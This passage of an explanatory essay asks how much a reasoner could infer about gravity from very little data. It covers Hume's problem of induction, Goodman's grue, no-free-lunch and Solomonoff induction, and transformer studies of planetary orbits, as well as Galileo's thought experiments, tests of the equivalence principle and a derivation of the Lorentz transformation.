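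Newton, however, found the law of gravity without experimenting on the planets. No ground stops the motion of planets and moons, almost nothing slows them down, and they orbit at many different distances from the bodies that attract them. An observer can therefore compare the pull at different distances. The video of the apple covers only one metre of the 6,400 kilometres to the centre of the Earth, which is too little to show how the pull changes with distance.

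## Why every inference from few data depends on prior assumptions

Even the planetary observations Newton used covered only the past. His law also applies to the future, so he had to assume that gravity would continue to behave the same way. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such an assumption, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

### Bread and emeralds

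In one of Hume's examples, people expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because bread has done so before. This relies on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. *The Problem of Induction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Hume's argument as a dilemma. Pure reasoning can't establish the principle, because it proves only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Experience can't establish it either, because it shows only that the future has resembled the past so far, and concluding that this will continue assumes the principle. Hume thought that people make such inferences out of habit, a natural instinct that may work better than reasoning would, and he didn't recommend that they stop.

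In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even if we accept the principle, we can't tell from it what to expect. Suppose an object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both extend the pattern, but the first implies that emeralds first observed tomorrow will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

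Observing more emeralds today won't help us choose between the two hypotheses, because both fit them equally well. Likewise, all 14 frames of the apple video fit the hypothesis that apples speed up steadily until this video ends and then hang in the air.

Whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words are used to define it, so the time in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is artificial. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before midnight and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before midnight and bleen otherwise, and would think "green" was the artificial word.

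### A world in which nobody can learn

The no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, is a mathematical counterpart to Hume's argument. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with a learner that predicts each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how the earlier bowls turned out. Three days allow eight histories. Over those days, the learner might have any of seven records when it makes a guess. It needs one of two possible predictions for each record, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible learners.

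Each of the 128 learners makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, each learner is wrong half the time on average, so one that predicts no change does no better than one that always predicts a change.

The theorem depends on giving every history the same probability. This amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides each bowl, so earlier bowls provide no information about later ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this assumes a world in which learning is impossible, where all learners are unsurprisingly equally good. In the webcam example, almost every possible picture looks like the static on an untuned television, so under this assumption the machine would still predict static for the next frame after an hour of falling apples.

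An observer who knows nothing about the contents of an urn can start from different prior assumptions, which lead to different predictions. Suppose the observer draws a ball from an urn of black and white balls 100 times, putting it back each time, and 90 of the draws are white. If every proportion of white balls was equally probable at the start, the chance that the next draw is white is 91/102, or about 89 per cent. If every sequence of colours was equally probable, it is 50 per cent. Both assumptions seem impartial, but only the first allows the observer to learn from the earlier draws.

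Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one learner must first show that the world suits it, though he never claimed that all learners do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must equally justify treating all histories as equally probable, and that he has not done so.

A weaker result still holds despite their criticism. For any fixed rule that turns data into predictions, there is a world in which it does badly and some other rule does well. If oatmeal always turned out the opposite of what one learner predicted, that learner would be wrong every day, while another learner with this exact sequence built in would never be wrong. Solomonoff induction can avoid this in any computable world, because a world that always contradicted it would have to compute its predictions, which no program can do. This relies on the assumption that some program generates the world.

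### Short in which language?

Solomonoff induction also assumes that short programs are more probable than long ones, but a program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with basic terms for green and blue, the program for Goodman's "all emeralds are grue" is longer than the one for "all emeralds are green" because it has to specify midnight. In a language with basic terms for grue and bleen, the program for "green" would be the longer one.

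There is a limit to how much the language can matter. A programmer can run programs from language B in language A by adding an interpreter, which is itself a program of fixed length. If the longer of the two interpreters between A and B has c bits, then for every hypothesis H

|L_A(H) − L_B(H)| ≤ c

where L_A(H) and L_B(H) are the description lengths of H in the two languages. The constant c is the same for every hypothesis and doesn't grow with the data.

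With few data, though, c can determine which hypothesis is preferred. Changing the language can lengthen one hypothesis by up to c bits and shorten its rival by as much. Suppose c is 1,000 and Newton's law is 500 bits shorter than general relativity in one language. In a language with curved geometry built in, general relativity could be 500 bits shorter. The video provides almost no evidence for choosing between the two theories, so it can't be used to correct either ranking.

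*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes an extreme case, in which the right choice of general-purpose programming language makes Solomonoff induction predict any given continuation of any short record. For example, someone could design a language in which the single digit 1 is an instruction to print our three frames, followed by frames of the apple rising back into the hand. Nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural programming language that would rule out such designs.

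The usual defence, that the effect of the language fades as data come in, is a good one for a predictor with a long record. The fourth frame would eliminate the program with the climbing apple. More generally, switching from one language to another adds at most about c bits of surprise in total, however long the record becomes. But the defence doesn't help much with laws that agree about everything the camera can see. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, also points out that a bad enough choice of language can make the limit on error as large as you like.

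*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises a further problem. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so in practice it can only be approximated. Under the ideal method, different languages are guaranteed to lead to the same predictions eventually, but computable approximations need not converge in this way.

Another defence is to try to derive the preference for short programs instead of assuming it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* starts from the idea that our world is the output of a program whose bits were chosen at random. A world that needs only a short program is then more probable, because random bits are more likely to begin with a short program than with any particular long one. But the argument still depends on choosing a language for the program, and the claim that the world comes from a random program is at least as strong an assumption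 as the preference it is meant to justify.

### The track record of simple laws

Most physicists would probably defend simplicity by pointing to its results. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) describes the history of astronomy as a series of compressions. Kepler's three laws made it possible to calculate Venus's position on later days from a few observations. Newton's laws accounted for Kepler's and also covered moons, comets and objects falling on Earth.

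Simple rules have also failed. In the eighteenth century, the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. Adding 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 and dividing by 10 gives values close to the distances of the six planets then known, and one value, 2.8, where there is no planet. As *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* recounts, astronomers soon found Uranus almost exactly where the rule put the next planet, and began to look for one in the gap. They found the dwarf planet Ceres there in 1801. But the rule put the planet after Uranus at 38.8, and Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1. Despite the two earlier successes, most astronomers today regard the rule as a coincidence or at best a rough regularity.

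The record of simple laws is also somewhat biased, because physicists look for them and are more likely to find them than complicated ones. It is still impressive, because inverse-square laws and other short equations have worked in many places that nobody designed them for.

But the past success of simple laws is evidence from the world, so it cannot justify a preference for simplicity that is supposed to come before all evidence. Using it to predict that simple laws will keep succeeding brings back the second half of Hume's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who always expects patterns to reverse. This person's predictions have nearly always failed, so by their own rule the predictions should start succeeding. The record of past success therefore can't persuade anyone who doesn't already expect past patterns to continue. Some philosophers accept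 this and treat the record as a check that our beliefs are consistent. That check is useful to a scientist who already trusts induction, and it also means that the preference for simple laws is partly learned.

### A network that predicts orbits

If several laws fit the same data, a learner's choice among them depends on its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this dependence to test whether a neural network that predicts planetary orbits had found Newton's laws.

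The network was a transformer, the type behind current language models, with 109 million adjustable numbers. It learned from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets moving around a star under Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave the network the bin numbers as a sequence of symbols, or tokens. There were 20 billion tokens in total, and the network's only task was to predict the next token.

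It predicted very well on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a new task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's laws should need only a few examples. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The masses can't explain the failure, because they had scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which left only distance and direction to work out. A very simple comparison program, which averaged the two most similar examples, did well on the same task, but it had direct access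 to the true masses, positions and velocities.

In a larger test, the researchers trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a formula-finding program to summarise its predictions for new systems. Running that program on five samples produced five different laws, including F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where r is the distance and m₁ is one of the masses. Three of the five did not include distance. The comparison program's predictions led to Newton's law every time.

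A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light apples fall alike, so the network could not have learned the mass from positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces for each test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong. These formulas are probably a sign that the predictions followed no short law, since a formula-finding program will return a formula even when no such law exists. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had picked up separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

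A small test also covered three language models from mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces without being told what the numbers represented. Most of the results were poor. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the test is weak evidence of what language models can do now.

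### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause of the failure and finds that three modest changes are enough to make a transformer represent Newtonian forces.

Liu and colleagues first examined the bins used to encode position. To an untrained network, bins 3,000 and 3,001 are unrelated symbols, and it has to learn from examples that they are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that Vafa's trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from its internal code for the bins had an R² of 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such a poor map makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone its inverse square. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions had similar representations from the start.

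This created another problem, because the network has to use its own predictions as input to predict a long path, and small errors build up until the predicted planet crashes into the Sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the positions the network saw during training, so that it had to learn to predict well from slightly wrong positions. The noise was typically 0.1 units, for orbits whose average radius ranged from 0.5 to 2 units. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

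Even then, whether the network favoured Newton's approach depended on its attention window, the number of past positions it could use for each prediction. Liu and colleagues checked how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from the network's internal activity. The table gives the approximate R² for two window lengths.

| Quantity | Window of 100 positions | Window of 2 positions |
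|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | 0.998 | 0.9 |

With the long window, the network fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had. With the short window, it represented the force at the planet's current position. Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results.

The formula for acceleration in the apple video helps to explain this. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions, Δt is the time between them and a is the acceleration, the next position is approximately

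r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a × Δt²

A network with a window of two positions has r₁ and r₂, so it only needs to work out a, which depends only on where the planet is now. Two noisy positions are too few to fit an ellipse accurately. With 100 positions, most of the noise averages out. The ellipse stays the same throughout the orbit, so the network can estimate it accurately and continue along it.

The ellipse also gave better predictions. Liu and colleagues found that errors shrank as the window grew, so choosing the window by accuracy alone would have led to Kepler's approach. Every path in the training data was an ellipse around the same central mass, so the data could not show the advantage of a law that also covers falling apples and comets on open paths. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network that represents forces would do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They used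 a simpler set-up than Vafa and colleagues, with one planet at a time, and did not repeat the test of training on a few forces. To find a force inside the network, they also had to know what they were looking for.

By choosing one window length out of 100, the researchers added fewer than seven bits of information. But they chose two because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the present position and velocity determine what happens next, and two successive positions supply both. Someone who didn't know this would have had no obvious reason to prefer the network with a window length of two, which had larger errors. Kepler relied on assumptions too. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a Keplerian model assumes that planets follow simple geometrical paths around the Sun, and that Mars's apparent motion comes from the relative motion of Mars and the Earth.

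### How few is few?

An inference can draw on more evidence than the new observations alone. Hume remarked that human instincts match the course of nature very well. Evolution provides an explanation he didn't have, since animals with badly wrong expectations tended to leave fewer offspring. A person who watches one apple fall therefore also draws on the results of a very long series of trials. Those trials mostly involved objects falling a few metres, for which a steady downward acceleration is close enough, so they would not have helped anyone infer that spacetime is curved.

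Earlier science can supply that head start. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) suggests giving Solomonoff induction prior knowledge as an extra input and measuring how many more bits it takes to specify each hypothesis. If the input is a library that describes a million theories, specifying general relativity takes only about 20 more bits, enough to identify it among the million. Without the library, it might take something like the 8,192 bits of the kilobyte estimate. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* adds that with so much prior knowledge, the choice of programming language hardly affects the predictions, because the library and the new data together make a long record.

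Training does something similar without an explicit library. Young models it with a method that starts with many possible languages and gives more weight to those that predicted earlier datasets well. As the number of datasets grows, the method's average excess error falls to zero, provided that new data come from the same source. But Young proves that this method is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction with a particular language, so a learner that improves its assumptions with experience still has to start with some.

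For a machine that has read a physics library, three frames of an apple add very little to the vast evidence it already has. It would be no surprise if general relativity were among its hypotheses, because it could have considered the theory before seeing any of the frames.

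## Whether reasoning alone can establish a fact about the world

Most scientists would say that all knowledge of physics ultimately rests on observation. Some philosophers think a good enough reasoner can establish certain facts about nature without observation. If they are right, a superintelligence with only three frames of video might make up for the missing data by reasoning more.

### Hume's fork and Kant's geometry

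In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume divides the objects of human inquiry into two kinds, a division philosophers call Hume's fork. Thought alone can discover relations of ideas, such as Pythagoras's theorem, which would hold even if nature contained no triangles. Matters of fact cannot be discovered this way, because their opposites are always conceivable. Someone who had never seen anything dropped could study a stone indefinitely and find no hint that it would fall rather than rise when let go in mid-air.

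Hume does give mathematics a part in physics. In his example, experience teaches that the force of a moving body depends on its mass multiplied by its velocity. Someone who knows this can calculate how fast a small weight must move to shift a large one. They use mathematics to apply the law, but they could not have discovered it by calculating.

A weakness of Hume's test is that people can seem to conceive of things that turn out to be contradictory. For example, people can easily imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, although Euclid proved that there isn't one. A supposed law of nature might likewise seem conceivable but contain a hidden contradiction, in which case reasoning alone could rule it out.

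Immanuel Kant thought Hume had missed a kind of knowledge. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that we know some statements a priori, without appeal to particular observations, even though denying them involves no contradiction. His main example was Euclid's geometry. Kant accepted that the idea of two straight lines enclosing a figure is not contradictory, but he held that no such figure could exist in space. He argued that space is the form in which the human mind arranges whatever it perceives outside itself, so everything we perceive there has to obey Euclid's geometry.

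In the nineteenth century, mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which some of Euclid's axioms fail. On a globe, the straightest lines are great circles such as the meridians, and any two of them meet twice. This did little to weaken Kant's position, since he had never claimed that Euclid's axioms were logically necessary. A stronger objection came from physics. In 1979 astronomers found two images of a single quasar, the very bright core of a distant galaxy. Another galaxy, between the quasar and Earth, had bent the quasar's light so that it arrived by two routes. If a straight line is the path that light takes through empty space, as surveyors usually assume, then two straight lines can enclose a figure.

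A follower of Kant could answer that space is Euclidean and the light is bent. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already pointed out that such an answer is always possible, and Einstein (1921), in *Geometry and Experience*, concedes this in principle. An observation can conflict only with geometry and the rest of physics together, so anyone willing to complicate the physics can keep Euclidean geometry. But once physicists agree to treat solid rods and light rays as their standards of length and straightness, only experience can show whether space is Euclidean. Kant's example then becomes a decision about how to describe space, which doesn't help predict how light will pass a galaxy.

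### Einstein in 1921 and 1933

Einstein's 1921 lecture "Geometry and Experience" argues that mathematical statements are certain only in so far as they do not refer to reality. In modern geometry, "point" and "line" mean only what the axioms require. A statement about the world needs the further assumption that real rods behave like Euclid's lines, which might be false.

Twelve years later, Einstein sounded much more like a rationalist. In an Oxford lecture, published as *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (1934), he said that physicists could discover the laws of nature by purely mathematical construction, and that in a certain sense "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". Yet earlier in the same lecture he had said that logical thinking by itself gives no knowledge of the world, and that all such knowledge starts and ends with experience.

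These statements are compatible if finding a law and establishing it are separate tasks. Einstein thought that nobody could deduce the basic concepts of physics from experience, because Newton's theory and his own use very different concepts and both fit a large part of the facts. Physicists have to invent the concepts, and he recommended looking for the simplest equations that a given kind of mathematical object can satisfy. They then test against experience whether the result is useful. Einstein trusted simplicity because simple laws had worked so far, so even his choice of equations relied on past experience. He claimed that this method leads from the assumption of a curved four-dimensional geometry to general relativity, but that assumption already contains a good deal of physics.

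Einstein's newest example turned out badly. He and the mathematician Walther Mayer had devised mathematical objects called semivectors, and the simplest equations for semivectors seemed to explain why there are two kinds of particle with opposite charges and different masses. The physicist Valentin Bargmann soon showed that semivectors were only combinations of objects already in use, and Einstein dropped them. Physicists later found that the proton, the heavier of the two particles, consists of smaller ones.

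### Two stones tied together

The best-known attempt to settle a question about nature by reasoning alone is in Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), in a passage Fowler reproduces in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*. Aristotle had taught that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weights. Galileo's spokesman imagines tying a large stone that falls at a speed of eight to a small one that falls at a speed of four. The small stone should slow the large one, and the large one should speed up the small one, so the pair should fall at a speed between four and eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall faster than eight.

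Galileo's conclusion that large and small stones fall equally fast follows from the premises that a body's speed depends only on its weight and that two joined bodies never fall faster than the faster of them or slower than the slower. Identical one-kilogram stones must all fall at the same speed. Two of them joined also fall at that speed, so any two-kilogram body does too. Adding a third stone gives the same speed for three kilograms, and so on for any number. The same argument with one-gram stones covers the weights in between.

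That chain of steps is a relation of ideas, so we can check it without dropping anything. Whether it applies to real stones depends on the premises, and the premise about joined bodies can fail in air. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, discusses two lead balls melted into one. The new ball has less surface for its weight, so air slows it less. If the original balls were equal, its top speed is about 12 per cent higher than theirs. Heavy lead balls therefore fall faster than light ones over a long drop through air, and this involves no contradiction.

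The premise could have failed in a vacuum too. If the pull on a body grew with the square of its mass, joining two stones would make both fall faster. It would be very strange, though not contradictory, if a single hair tied between the stones could make this difference, and much of the argument's appeal comes from that strangeness. Galileo seems to have thought that the premise needed support from experience. El Skaf reports that in an early version of the argument, in a manuscript of about 1590, Galileo defended the premise with everyday examples, such as a piece of wood tied to an inflated bladder.

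### Brown and Norton on where the knowledge comes from

James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, argues that Galileo's thought experiment about tied stones gives us a priori knowledge of nature. He argues that moving from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's required no new data, and that Galileo's conclusion isn't a truth of logic. Bodies could have fallen at speeds that depended on their colour without contradiction, because tying two red stones together doesn't make a redder stone. Brown suggests that laws of nature are relations between abstract properties, and that in a good thought experiment the mind perceives such a relation directly, much as some philosophers think mathematicians perceive facts about numbers. He allows that this perception can be mistaken, as eyesight can.

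Norton, whose account of Curie's crystals came up earlier, takes the opposite view. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, he argues that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in picturesque form. Thinking can only transform what people already know, so if a thought experiment yields knowledge of nature, some of its premises must come from experience, perhaps without anybody noticing. On this account, Galileo needed no new data because he and his readers had handled tied and falling objects all their lives.

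Norton has managed to rewrite every thought experiment he has examined as an argument. Brown replies that this doesn't prove the original worked that way. He gives the example of a staircase of squares, with one square in the top row, two in the next and so on down to n. A diagonal line through the staircase shows at a glance that

1 + 2 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2

since the squares fill half of a large square of side n, plus n half-squares along the diagonal. The usual proof goes step by step from each number to the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see that proof in the picture, about half say they do. This is a reasonable point about how people come to be convinced, but the formula is a relation of ideas, so it doesn't show that anyone can perceive a law of nature.

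Norton's better objection is that thought experiments sometimes contradict each other. The ancient Greek philosopher Archytas imagined standing at the edge of the universe and holding out a stick. Either the stick goes through, so there is space beyond, or something stops it, and that thing must be in space too. He concluded that space must be infinite. Aristotle argued that it must be finite. He imagined an endless pointer in an infinite universe, which starts out parallel to an endless line and turns towards it. The pointer crosses the line as soon as it has turned at all, but whatever angle we pick, it has already crossed at a smaller one. There is therefore no first crossing, which Aristotle thought absurd.

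If these are arguments, we can look for the mistakes. Aristotle was wrong to require a first crossing, just as it would be wrong to require a smallest number above zero. Archytas assumed that a finite space must have an edge. Einstein's 1921 lecture explains that it need not, because a limited number of paper discs will cover a globe, yet nobody sliding a disc around on it ever reaches a boundary. He says that whether our own space is finite is a question for experience. Brown's theory gives no comparable way to find out which thinker misperceived, since nobody knows what makes the perception of laws worse in the way that darkness and distance make eyesight worse.

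Norton has the stronger case on Galileo's stones. Galileo's argument depends on a premise that we can state. Experience supports that premise for many bodies, but it is false for melted lead balls in air. Brown could say that we perceive when the premise holds, but a lifetime of handling objects would explain our confidence equally well.

### From weight to material

Even if both premises are granted for stones, the argument leaves open whether stone and gold fall at the same speed. Galileo restricted his conclusion to bodies of the same specific gravity, or density, and El Skaf argues that he had good reason to. In the manuscript of 1590, after the argument about tied bodies, Galileo proposed that bodies in a vacuum fall at speeds proportional to their densities. Gold would then fall more than twice as fast as copper. This theory doesn't lead to the old contradiction, because densities don't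 add when bodies are tied together, as weights do. A lump of gold tied to a lump of copper has an average density between the two, so the theory predicts an intermediate speed.

By 1638 Galileo had changed his mind, in large part because of observations. In mercury, gold sinks while lead floats, but in air a gold ball dropped from 100 cubits (roughly 50 metres) lands ahead of a copper one by less than the width of four fingers. Since differences in speed shrink as the medium gets thinner, he thought it "highly probable" that they would vanish in a vacuum. He also noted that a lead ball gets proportionally further ahead of an inflated bladder the longer they fall. Their densities stay the same throughout, so he attributed the widening gap to the growing resistance of the air.

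The Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös tested this much more precisely by hanging different materials from the two ends of a rod on a fine wire. Gravity pulls each material towards the Earth, while the Earth's rotation tends to fling it outwards in proportion to its inertia. If gravity pulled one material harder for the same inertia, the two would hang in slightly different directions and twist the wire. Eötvös and his colleagues found no difference to within about five parts in a billion.

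In 1986 physicists reexamining Eötvös's figures proposed a weak "fifth force" that depends on chemical composition. Brown leaves readers to work out whether Galileo's style of argument could rule out such a force. It couldn't, because joining two bodies averages their proportions of aluminium, just as it averages their densities. Physicists had to build better balances to test for the force, and in the first decade of this century they reached a precision of two parts in 10¹³ without finding a difference in acceleration between materials.

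The most precise test so far took place in orbit, where bodies can fall for months. Touboul, Métris and colleagues (2022), in *MICROSCOPE mission*, report on a satellite that carried two hollow cylinders, one inside the other, made of platinum and titanium alloys. Electric forces held both in place as they fell around the Earth, so a difference in those forces would have revealed a difference in fall. The satellite's rotation meant that any such signal would rise and fall at a known frequency. The result is a ratio of the two accelerations, a₁ and a₂:

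η = 2(a₁ − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂) = (−1.5 ± 2.3 ± 1.5) × 10⁻¹⁵

The first uncertainty is random and the second is an upper limit on systematic error. Together they come to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the result is consistent with zero. Two bodies that differed by this much would be less than two proton widths apart after our one-metre fall.

Much of the work went into ruling out other explanations. A second pair of cylinders, both made of platinum, showed no difference either, as expected. Small disturbances, probably from crackling insulation, could be mistaken for the signal, so Touboul and colleagues removed them from the data. They then added an artificial difference and checked that their analysis still found it.

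Physicists have theoretical reasons to keep testing whether all materials fall at the same rate. Touboul and colleagues note that string theory and other attempts to go beyond general relativity tend to include particles that would make different materials fall very slightly differently. Someone reasoning from these theories might not expect the exact equality that general relativity predicts.

### Kepler's solids and Eddington's number

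In 1596 Johannes Kepler believed he had worked out why there were exactly six planets. Euclid had proved that only five regular solids exist, shapes like the cube whose faces and corners are all alike. Kepler gave each planet a spherical shell to move in and placed one solid in each of the five gaps, with its corners touching the shell outside and its faces touching the shell inside. Each solid fixes the ratio between the sizes of the two shells. The table compares these ratios with modern figures, which divide the outer planet's smallest distance from the Sun by the inner planet's greatest.

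| Gap | Solid | Ratio from the solid | Modern ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn and Jupiter | Cube | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Jupiter and Mars | Tetrahedron | 3.00 | 2.97 |
| Mars and Earth | Dodecahedron | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| Earth and Venus | Icosahedron | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| Venus and Mercury | Octahedron | 1.73 | 1.54 |

Kepler explained away some of the misfits, and for Mercury he used a different sphere inside the octahedron, which lowered the ratio to 1.41. But the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which Kepler began to use in 1600, were accurate enough to show that the scheme did not fit. Kepler added musical harmonies to improve the fit and never gave up the solids. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus, which seemed to confirm the Titius–Bode rule, but there was no sixth regular solid to place between it and Saturn. Euclid's theorem is correct, but Kepler was wrong to think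 it had anything to do with planets.

The astronomer Arthur Eddington tried to derive the fine-structure constant, a number without units that measures the strength of the electric force between particles. By 1929 measurements put its inverse near 137. Eddington derived exactly 136, from the fact that a symmetric table with 16 rows and 16 columns has 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 independent entries. When the measurements stayed near 137, he found a theoretical reason to add one.

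Better measurements later ruled out 137 too. The inverse of the fine-structure constant is about 137.036, and the difference from 137 is more than a million times the remaining uncertainty. The change from 136 to 137 should already have raised doubts, because an argument that can be adjusted to give either number doesn't predict either one.

### Contradictions, consequences and exclusions

Reasoning did better where Galileo used it to work out what a hypothesis implied. Aristotle's other rule of fall was that a body's speed is inversely proportional to the density of the medium. In the passage from Fowler, Galileo takes a wooden ball that falls through air at a speed of 20 and supposes that water is ten times as dense. The ball should then sink through water at a speed of 2, but wood floats. People had known for thousands of years that wood floats, and this became evidence against the rule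 once somebody worked out what the rule predicted.

Galileo also considered a rule in which a falling body's speed is proportional to the distance it has fallen. This sounds as natural as the correct rule, in which speed is proportional to time, but it implies that a body at rest would never start to fall. Under this rule, a body takes as long to fall from one centimetre below its starting point to two as from two to four, because it covers twice the distance at twice the speed. It also takes that long from half a centimetre to one, from a quarter to a half, and so on. Leaving the starting point would therefore take infinitely many equal intervals of time. Norton and Roberts, in *Galileo's Refutation of the Speed-Distance Law of Fall Rehabilitated*, show that Galileo nearly reached this result but at the last step confused it with a fall that takes no time.

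The webcam machine could use this argument to reject the rule without measuring any speed, but it would still have to see the apple at rest and then falling.

A contradiction also leaves open which premise to give up. Norton makes this point about arguments that end in a contradiction generally, and the tied stones are an example. An Aristotelian could give up either the rule about weight or the premise about joined bodies, and for lead balls melted together in air, the premise about joined bodies is the one that fails. AI systems already prove long-open mathematical conjectures, which suggests that a superintelligence would probably find such contradictions much faster than people do. It could also work out which experiment would best separate two theories of gravity, but it could not learn from the theories alone whether platinum and titanium fall at the same rate.

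## How much of relativity follows from principles

Einstein's two theories of relativity are the strongest evidence that a law can be found mostly by reasoning. A few general principles, none of which involves light, almost determine special relativity, his 1905 theory of how measurements of length and time depend on motion. A longer list almost determines general relativity. In both cases, one or two constants must still be measured. Measurements also played a large part in how physicists arrived at the principles.

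### One free constant

Suppose an observer on a railway platform records a lamp flash at distance x along the platform and time t. An observer on a train passing at speed v records the same flash at distance x′ and time t′. Each observer measures distance from their own mark, and both start their clocks when the two marks pass each other. Common sense gives x′ = x − vt and t′ = t.

In *Some general remarks on the principle of relativity* (1910), Ignatowsky asked which formulas are possible if we assume only that space and time have certain symmetries and that the laws of nature are the same for all observers in steady motion (the relativity principle). The steps below mostly follow Lévy-Leblond's 1976 version, *One more derivation of the Lorentz transformation*.

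Start with uniform space and time. A metre rod must have the same length for the train's observer wherever on the platform it lies, which rules out terms such as x² and leaves only multiples of x and t. The train's mark, where x′ = 0, is at x = vt for the observer on the platform. The formulas must therefore be

x′ = γ(x − vt)

t′ = γ(λt − μx)

where γ, λ and μ are unknown numbers that may depend on v.

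The next assumption is isotropy, which means that no direction in space is special. If both observers count distances leftwards instead of rightwards, then x, x′ and v all change sign, and the formulas must still hold. This requires γ and λ to be the same for v and −v, and μ to change sign with v.

The relativity principle lets the train's observer treat the platform as moving and use the same formulas with −v. Converting the platform's numbers into the train's and back must return the original numbers, which requires λ = 1 and γ²(1 − vμ) = 1.

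Only one unknown is left. Suppose a trolley rolls forward inside the train at speed u. Converting from platform to train and then from train to trolley must give a formula of the same kind as converting directly. This works only if μ divided by the speed is the same for the trolley as for the train. The two speeds can have any values, so the ratio must be a constant, κ, that is the same for all observers:

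x′ = (x − vt) / √(1 − κv²)

t′ = (t − κvx) / √(1 − κv²)

The same step shows how speeds combine. The trolley's speed relative to the platform is

w = (u + v) / (1 + κuv)

If κ is zero, these are Galileo's rules, which match common sense. If κ is 1/c², where c is the speed of light, they are Einstein's rules, the Lorentz transformations. Combining c with any other speed then gives c, and combining half of c with half of c gives four-fifths of c.

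A negative κ gives absurd results. If s = 1/√(−κ), combining speeds of 2s and s in one direction gives 3s in the opposite direction. Lévy-Leblond excludes this case by assuming that causes come before their effects for every observer. A negative κ would violate this assumption because, for any two events at different places, some observer would find their order reversed.

### Finding the value of κ

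Ignatowsky wrote that the value and sign of the constant κ must come from experiment. He realised that the shortening of a moving metre rod would be too small to measure directly, so he used the known electric field of a moving charge, which is flattened by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). He also called κ positive and non-zero because it is one over the square of a speed. His derivation does not support this, since κ = 0 satisfies every step.

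Drory (2014), in *The Necessity of the Second Postulate in Special Relativity*, argues that κ = 0 and κ > 0 give two incompatible theories, so choosing between them requires a further postulate, not just a value for κ. Until we choose, we can't tell whether two observers agree about lengths or about which events are simultaneous. No experiment could show that κ is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than some limit. At everyday speeds, the two theories give almost the same results. For a passenger walking forward at two metres per second in a train moving at 50, Einstein's rule gives a combined speed about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second lower than the 52 given by simple addition.

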